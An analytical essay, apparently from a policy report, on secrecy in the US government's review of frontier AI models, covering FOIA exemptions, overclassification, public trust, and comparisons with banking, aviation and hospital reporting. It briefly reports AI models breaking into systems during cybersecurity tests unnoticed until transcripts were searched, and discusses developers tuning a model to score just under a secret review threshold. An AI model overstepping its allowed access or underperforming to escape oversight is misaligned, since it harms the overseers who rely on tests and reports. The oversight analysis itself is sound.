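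One argument for secrecy is that developers could game a published test. Suppose a model is covered once it completes 60% of a secret set of hacking tasks. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to score 58% and escape review. This argument would be strong if the scheme were compulsory, but it is weaker for a voluntary scheme, because developers can avoid review by declining to take part. Even so, a participant might cheat to get a clean result and the government's goodwill, and a hostile state could learn from the tasks which attacks the NSA fears most. Both are good reasons to keep the tasks and the threshold secret.

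The government also says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted by developers. Such a list would help rivals find customers to approach. It could also help thieves, since an organisation with early access to a model that is good at hacking is an obvious target. If the government published the lists, developers might stop supplying them.

Neither argument gives much reason to hide how the review works. A developer cannot game rules about who may log in to its model during the review or how long officials have to decide.

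### What critics say the secrecy costs

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to the President on September 9 asking for the framework's release. They ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. In the letter, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they accept that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but say the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

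**Excluded companies.** The letter argues that sharing the framework only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that the administration generally left them out of its talks. Protect Democracy adds that companies cannot know what they would be expected to do under a framework they have not seen. The disadvantage is limited, because the framework is voluntary and many smaller developers' models are probably not advanced enough to be covered. But secrecy still makes it harder for them to plan. A developer that expects to have a covered model next year may need secure facilities, access logs and a month in its release schedule, and its larger competitors can prepare for these now.

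Members of Congress are writing bills on the same subject, including the FRONTIER Act, and would benefit from knowing how the existing review works. This is perhaps the critics' strongest argument, because the administration could share the rules with Congress without publishing them. FOIA's exemptions give agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress, and congressional committees routinely handle classified documents. Concerns about hostile states or rival companies therefore do not explain why legislators should not see the rules.

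The coalition warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Asking three leading developers to comment on a draft is not evidence of capture, because officials need to know whether a rule is workable and these companies know a great deal about that. But an agency ordinarily publishes a draft regulation, so anyone can object to a clause that favours the companies it consulted. Because these rules are unpublished, only the consulted companies would be able to notice such a clause.

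In its request, Protect Democracy also raises the possibility of political favouritism, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report that President Trump has taken a close interest in companies' donations. It offers no evidence that a donation affected any review. But while the criteria and the partners are secret, it is hard for critics to confirm the suspicion or for honest officials to disprove it.

Outside evaluators complain, on more technical grounds, that the people now working on safeguards cannot tell whether the government's review tests for failures like July's Hugging Face breach, or whether their work duplicates or conflicts with federal requirements. OpenAI and independent researchers published detailed accounts of the breach within about six weeks. Allied governments face similar uncertainty. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops developers from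 sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to the EU's AI Office, which has its own legal power to demand access.

### What the government could release under each ground

Exemption 1, the national security exemption, could properly cover the test tasks, the threshold and details of how the government protects the models it receives. It is much harder to apply to the steps of the review, the time limits, the officials who decide, and any way for developers to contest a decision. Some of this is already in the published order, such as the provision that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days. If the framework repeats that provision, releasing it could hardly damage national security. Governments often publish a main document and put the secret parts in a classified annex.

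The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 under Exemption 3. That law shields information about cyber threats and defences that companies and others share with the federal government. It might protect a vulnerability that a developer reported during a review, but it fits the framework badly, because the government wrote that document and gave it to the companies. The government may argue that the framework incorporates defensive measures that companies had shared, but that argument would cover only the passages containing those measures.

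Of the 30 records, the May draft of the executive order has the strongest claim to protection from disclosure, because it is a draft and contains legal advice. However, the government cites this draft as its record on the legal authority for both programmes, so withholding it leaves the public unable to learn what that authority is. FOIA does not require officials to answer questions, but they could state the authority in a sentence without releasing any advice.

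The protection for deliberation ends with the decision, so it does not cover the finished framework. Officials also shared the framework with companies that had a stake in it. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat papers exchanged between an agency and self-interested outsiders as internal. The government has a better argument under the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the government had circulated widely, and criticised governing by "secret law".

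The government claims Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, only for the messages about trusted partners, not for the framework. A customer list is a standard example of such information, and *Argus Leader* makes it easier to withhold. The government's decision about who gets early access is less clearly the company's information, even if officials picked the names from the company's list. The government could publish the selection criteria, the number of partners in each sector and whether any are foreign, without naming a customer. It could also ask partners whether they object to being named once the model is on general sale, when a thief has less to gain from knowing who had it early.

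### The testing centre and later commitments

A news report in November said that officials had asked staff at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to report to the White House. There may be a good administrative reason for this, since a review involving several agencies needs a coordinator, and a developer would probably rather deal with a single office.

The change could also make the review harder for outsiders to examine. FOIA applies to the Commerce Department and to White House offices with their own duties, such as ONCD and OSTP, but courts have long held that it does not apply to the President's closest advisers. CAISI's test results should remain Commerce records whoever its staff report to, but the instructions staff receive might not be, and the government could more easily claim that the staff's advice is a presidential communication. Testers who answer directly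 to the White House may also find it harder to report unwelcome results about a company it favours, or reassuring results about one it does not.

The federal framework for reviewing AI models is still unpublished. The administration has disclosed more about what companies have since promised to do, including which of them will hire outside auditors under September's White House accord. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due in January, and the case for publishing them is at least as strong as the case for publishing the framework, because customers and investors will not know what an auditor's approval means unless they can read the standards.

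## Why too much is marked secret, and what that costs in public trust

Officials withheld every page of the White House framework, perhaps out of caution. The person who decides whether to release a document usually takes the blame if the release does harm and gets no credit if it does good. An outsider might still suspect that the officials had something to hide.

### An official's reasons to withhold

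Suppose an official is deciding whether to release a report. There is a 1% chance that release will lead to harm, which would cost society 200 (the unit doesn't matter) and would cost the official 100, perhaps through a ruined career. The public would gain 5 from reading the report, and the official would get none of that. On average, release has these effects:

- **Society** gains 5 − (1% × 200) = 3.
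- **The official** loses 1% × 100 = 1.

Society would be better off with the report in public, but the official withholds it.

On these numbers, releasing a report is worthwhile for society whenever the chance of harm is below 2.5%, because 2.5% of 200 is 5. But the official will withhold it unless the chance is zero. A nearly harmless report and a very dangerous one therefore get the same mark, so nobody can tell from the mark how dangerous a report is.

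A penalty for withholding too much could correct this. Suppose reviewers check one decision in ten, and an official loses 25 for each report that they find was wrongly withheld. The average penalty for wrongly withholding a report is then 2.5, so the official will release any report with less than a 2.5% chance of causing harm, which is what society wants. Nobody can measure risks this finely, but the example suggests that a regulator can improve decisions by reviewing only a sample, provided that officials face a penalty for bad ones.

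In practice, officials seem to face no penalty for marking too much secret. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 allows federal agencies to reward employees who classify documents accurately or challenge a wrong marking. It also required the agencies' inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, to review how well classification was working. The *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from the inspectors' joint council, CIGIE, covers 13 of these reviews from 2013 and the follow-ups from 2016. No inspector found that an agency had given such a reward, and none reported a penalty for a wrong classification.

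The Defense Intelligence Agency's inspector general called its practices "overly protective and risk-averse" and deeply rooted in its culture, according to HuffPost (2014). That fits the incentive account, though ignorance of the rules probably explains some overclassification too. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, inspected one agency that had a good guide to what it should classify. None of the employees ISOO interviewed knew the guide existed (ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025)).

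An employee who redacts an AI company's safety report is in a similar position to the official, because a leaked secret hurts the employer, while openness mostly benefits other people. But a company, unlike an official, has some incentive to publish more, since customers may prefer a more open developer.

### How much secrecy is unnecessary?

In the 1990s, Congress set up a commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan to study government secrecy. The commission found that secrets were "whatever anyone with a stamp decides to stamp secret", as quoted in Government Executive's *Panel* (1997). In its *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997), it called for a law to govern classification, which then as now rested mainly on presidential orders. It proposed that classification lapse after ten years unless an agency renewed it, and that after 30 years the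 agency would have to demonstrate that disclosure would do harm (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press). The commission also argued that the government would protect its real secrets better if it classified less. Two decades later, Tom Blanton, who runs the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, told Congress that most of the recommendations had never been carried out (Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today*).

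Officials disagree widely about how much information is classified unnecessarily. In 2004 a senior Pentagon security official told Congress that perhaps half of classified information did not need to be classified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said the same of three-quarters of the classified material he had read. Rodney McDaniel, a senior White House security official under President Reagan, thought only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets.

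These people were measuring different things, and none of them had drawn a random sample. There is no generally accepted definition of overclassification, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research and advocacy group, points out in *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*. A document might count because one paragraph needs no protection, because someone marked it Top Secret when Secret would have done, or because it was dangerous when written and no longer is. Kean was reading files about attacks that had already happened, so he probably saw many of the last kind.

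The inspectors' reviews suggest much less overclassification. Only five of the 13 inspectors found any in 2013, and three did in 2016. But according to FAS, the Defense Department's inspector mostly examined whether staff had followed procedure and hardly considered whether the information needed to be secret.

Checks on procedure can also make overclassification look worse than it is. The inspector general of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, found classification errors in 114 of 134 documents (FAS). The Justice Department's inspector general found 357 marking errors in 141 documents, many in the fields that record who classified a document and why (Courthouse News). ISOO found errors in 34% of the 161 documents it inspected in the 2024 fiscal year, most often a missing list of sources. These figures show a lot of carelessness, but a document with no list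 of sources may still be correctly marked secret.

Appeals come closer to testing whether a document needs to be secret. Someone whose declassification request is refused can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from several departments, so the agency that refused does not have the final say. The National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019) gives the results for 3,168 documents between 1996 and 2019. The panel released 32% in full and 43% in part, and upheld the agency's decision on 25%. In the 2024 fiscal year, it released additional material from 26 of 33 documents.

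The appeals do not show that three-quarters of all classified documents contain something the government should release. A small group of researchers files most of them (LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024)), and experienced researchers presumably choose cases they expect to win, much as the EPA challenged the chemical claims it already suspected. The documents are also old. One of the 2024 appeals concerned American involvement in Laos in 1961, and the release of those papers in 2024 does not show that officials were wrong to classify them at the time. Some documents remain secret even after decades. In 2026 the panel upheld the secrecy of a 1963 telegram about human intelligence (ISOO's *ISCAP Appeals 2015-053, 2012-132, & 2013-026* (2026)).

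The results are better evidence that agencies are poor judges of when information no longer needs to be secret. The panel has done little to change that. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praises the panel's fairness but reports no appreciable effect on how some agencies behave. An agency that loses an appeal only has to release the document. It can also expect a long wait for a ruling, because the panel decided 14 appeals in the 2024 fiscal year and had about 1,200 pending. Deciding them all at that rate would take about 85 years, although the panel also closed 44 appeals without a decision that year.

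### The legitimacy cost

An authority is legitimate when the public accepts, with good reason, that it is entitled to decide. Secrecy damages legitimacy when it weakens either that acceptance or the reasons for it. A regulator that hides its failures may keep the public's trust for years without deserving it, so high trust in a poll does not show that the damage is small.

The Information Security Oversight Office told the President in its 2024 report that overclassification and related problems "erode public trust", without explaining the basis for that claim. Critics of secrecy tend to combine the claims that it lowers trust, that it hides mistakes, and that it makes true reassurance hard to believe, but each claim needs separate evidence.

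The evidence that secrecy lowers trust is mixed, because what people learn from an open government may not impress them. In a Dutch experiment that Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen published in 2010, people read varying amounts of information about a local council's meetings. Those who got more information thought the council less competent than those who got none did. Those who got only restricted information thought it less honest about how it made decisions. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues later ran similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea, and found that transparency had little effect on trust in government and sometimes a negative one.

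A regulator that publishes its deliberations about an AI model should not expect the public to trust it more, because people may see that its officials are unsure and disagree with each other. But lower trust is not always a loss, since people who discover that a regulator is badly run are right to trust it less.

**Secrecy hides mistakes.** The current order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, which suggests that some are tempted to. The best-known American example began in 1948, when an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia and killed three civilian engineers, among others. Their widows sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying that the plane had been testing secret equipment, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report.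 A daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified report in 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment but showed that the Air Force had failed to fit heat shields meant to prevent engine fires.

Even this case is open to dispute, since a federal appeals court declined to reopen it in 2005, partly because details about the aircraft might have been sensitive at the time. A few famous cases also cannot show how often secrecy conceals a mistake, because successful concealments never come to light, but they do show that judges and legislators should read a document before accepting a claim about it. The evidence about AI companies is milder, but it does show that withheld material can be unflattering. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring because of the examples the company left out of its public risk report.

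**Secrecy makes true reassurance hard to believe.** This claim has the most direct experimental support. Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues studied beliefs about TWA Flight 800, an airliner that exploded off New York in 1996, in *Classified or Coverup* (2016). Investigators concluded that vapour in a fuel tank had ignited, but some people believe that the US Navy shot the plane down and the government covered it up.

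The researchers recruited 2,524 people online and gave them all a short, balanced article on the crash. One group then read three government documents that supported the official explanation. A second group read the same documents with black boxes added only over blank space, so both groups had the same text. A control group read old recipes instead. Everyone then rated how likely various explanations were, and the researchers averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 6, where 6 meant the strongest belief in a conspiracy.

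| Group | Average belief in a conspiracy | Share who leaned towards a conspiracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% |
| Documents with black boxes | 2.52 | 24% |
| Documents without boxes | 2.32 | 18% |

The boxes had a small effect, raising belief in a conspiracy by 0.15 standard deviations. But this cancelled most of the benefit of publishing the documents, since people who read the version with boxes did not differ significantly in that belief from people who had read recipes. The experiment therefore supports the claim about reassurance but provides little evidence on whether secrecy lowers trust in general.

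Nyhan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a note saying that the government had made the redactions to protect aviation safety and national security. Readers of the redacted version still believed in a conspiracy more than readers of the unredacted one, but this time both groups believed in it less than the control group. So giving a reason for redactions, as California requires AI developers to do, may not be enough to remove suspicion.

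The participants were not a representative sample, and the study concerned a plane crash rather than an AI safety report. The researchers expect real redactions to have a larger effect than their harmless boxes, but they did not test this. They also did not test the effect of a statement from an outsider who had read the hidden text, such as METR's assurances about whether redactions affect its conclusions. Testing this would be useful because AI oversight now relies on such statements.

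### Bank supervision, and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

US bank regulators keep some of their assessments secret and publish others. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes. The bank learns its ratings but may not publish them. The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests, which estimate how much large banks would lose in an imagined crisis, and publishes each bank's results.

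Regulators keep bank ratings secret mainly to prevent runs. If depositors hear that a bank is weak, they may all withdraw their money at once and cause it to fail when it would otherwise have survived. Regulators took that risk in 2009, during the financial crisis, when they announced that ten of the 19 largest US banks needed a combined $75 billion or so in new capital. Investors calmed down, perhaps because seeing some banks fail the test made the other results easier to believe. The government had also promised to supply any capital the banks could not raise, so publication was not the only reason.

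Publishing the results of a weak test can reassure people who ought to worry. European regulators had a worse experience a year later, when they passed 84 of 91 banks, including Ireland's two largest. Within months, Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, found that the bank had 31 unresolved problems on its examiners' list, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners had been too slow to make the bank fix them. Because the examiners' findings were secret, no depositor, investor or member of Congress could ask why, and the secrecy did not prevent a run.

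That does not prove that the ratings should have been public. Publishing a poor rating in 2022 might only have caused the run earlier. Some of the ratings were also wrong. Examiners still considered the bank's handling of interest-rate risk, which later ruined it, satisfactory, and publishing that rating would have falsely reassured depositors. The bank's published accounts showed that its bonds had lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as its equity, but few customers reacted until it announced in March 2023 that it needed to raise money.

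The published stress tests did not help because the bank had grown too recently to face one before 2024. Even if the bank had taken the 2022 test, it would have been tested against a crisis with low interest rates, and it failed because rates rose. A regulator that publishes AI test results could mislead people in the same way if it did not say which models and dangers the tests left out.

The strongest argument for keeping bank ratings secret, that a bad one could start a run, does not apply to AI. Customers who leave a developer after a bad safety rating may cost it a lot of money, but leaving does not make its model more dangerous. A rating that pointed attackers to an unfixed weakness could make the model more dangerous, which is a reason to delay the details. The Federal Reserve published many of its confidential findings on Silicon Valley Bank within two months of the failure, when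 they could no longer start a run there. An AI regulator could do the same after a serious incident, once the developer had fixed the fault.

### Whom Americans trust to oversee AI

Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of the AI companies that ask them to accept secrecy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share at 74% in September, including 45% who had no trust. Only 3% had a lot. The same poll found that 86% favoured making developers meet independent safety standards even if that slowed them down.

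Public trust in the government is not much higher. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults in late September in which 31% approved of President Trump's handling of AI. Asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could be trusted.

In October a pollster aligned with progressives asked people to pick up to three bodies that they would most trust to regulate AI (Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The results were:

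- independent experts outside the government and the industry: 48%
- a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration: 33%
- AI companies: 21%
- an international organisation: 21%
- none of those listed: 17%

People were choosing favourites from a list, so the other 67% do not necessarily distrust a new agency. Still, two-thirds of Americans in the same survey wanted more regulation, while only a third named an agency among the bodies they would most trust to do it.

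These polls suggest that a company or agency that says "we have seen the evidence and it is fine" will persuade few people. They do not show that secrecy caused the distrust, because none of the questions mentioned secrecy and people have many other reasons to dislike AI companies, such as fear for their jobs.

Independent experts start with more public trust, but they could lose it. Olson (2026) reports in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that industry sceptics already point to financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic, and that some people with Washington connections are considering setting up rival evaluators. More evaluators would help only if the public could tell which were rigorous, and that is hard when most of the evidence is missing from their reports.

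### Does confidentiality make companies candid?

Defenders of secrecy have a good reply to much of this, which is that a regulator may learn more from confidential filings, making the public safer even though it knows less. A company that expects its filing to be published will have lawyers write it and will leave out doubts, near misses and anything else it can. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives this view some support, since the private version was franker than the public one about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

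Aviation provides the best evidence for this. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their mistakes. Pilots were wary of reporting to the agency that could punish them, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. NASA has since received well over a million reports.

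NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a database that anyone can search. Pilots are candid because they expect not to be punished, and the public can still read about the mistakes. The scheme supports hiding who made a report more than hiding what happened. It would be harder to copy for frontier AI because there are about five developers, and readers could often guess which one had made the mistake. A regulator could still offer lower penalties to a developer that reports its own failures.

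A promise of confidentiality may also achieve very little by itself. The EU promised to keep data centres' figures secret, but most eligible centres still failed to report them.

Compulsory reporting can also fail, as it has in American hospitals. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general compared patients' medical records with the incidents that hospital staff had reported to their own managers. Staff had reported only about 14% of the cases in which care had harmed a patient, often because they did not think of the event as something to report. The inspector general also looked at states that require hospitals to report serious harm to the government. Those laws covered about 12% of all harmful events, but hospitals had reported only roughly one in twelve of the events they were supposed to report. Staff had never entered most of the missing events in the hospitals' internal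 systems, so even candid managers could not have passed them on.

The same could easily happen with AI. Anthropic did not notice that its models had broken into systems during cybersecurity tests until it searched old transcripts. A confidential reporting duty would not have revealed these incidents sooner, but a duty to search the records, with inspectors to check the search, might have.

Candour matters most for information that is not on record, such as an engineer's private doubt about whether a safeguard works. If companies expect regulators to publish everything their staff write down, they may tell staff to write less. A regulator can reduce that risk by keeping such opinions confidential for a time. This reason for confidentiality does not apply to test scores, dates or the fact that an incident happened, because an inspector can find those in the company's files even if the company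 is unwilling to share them.
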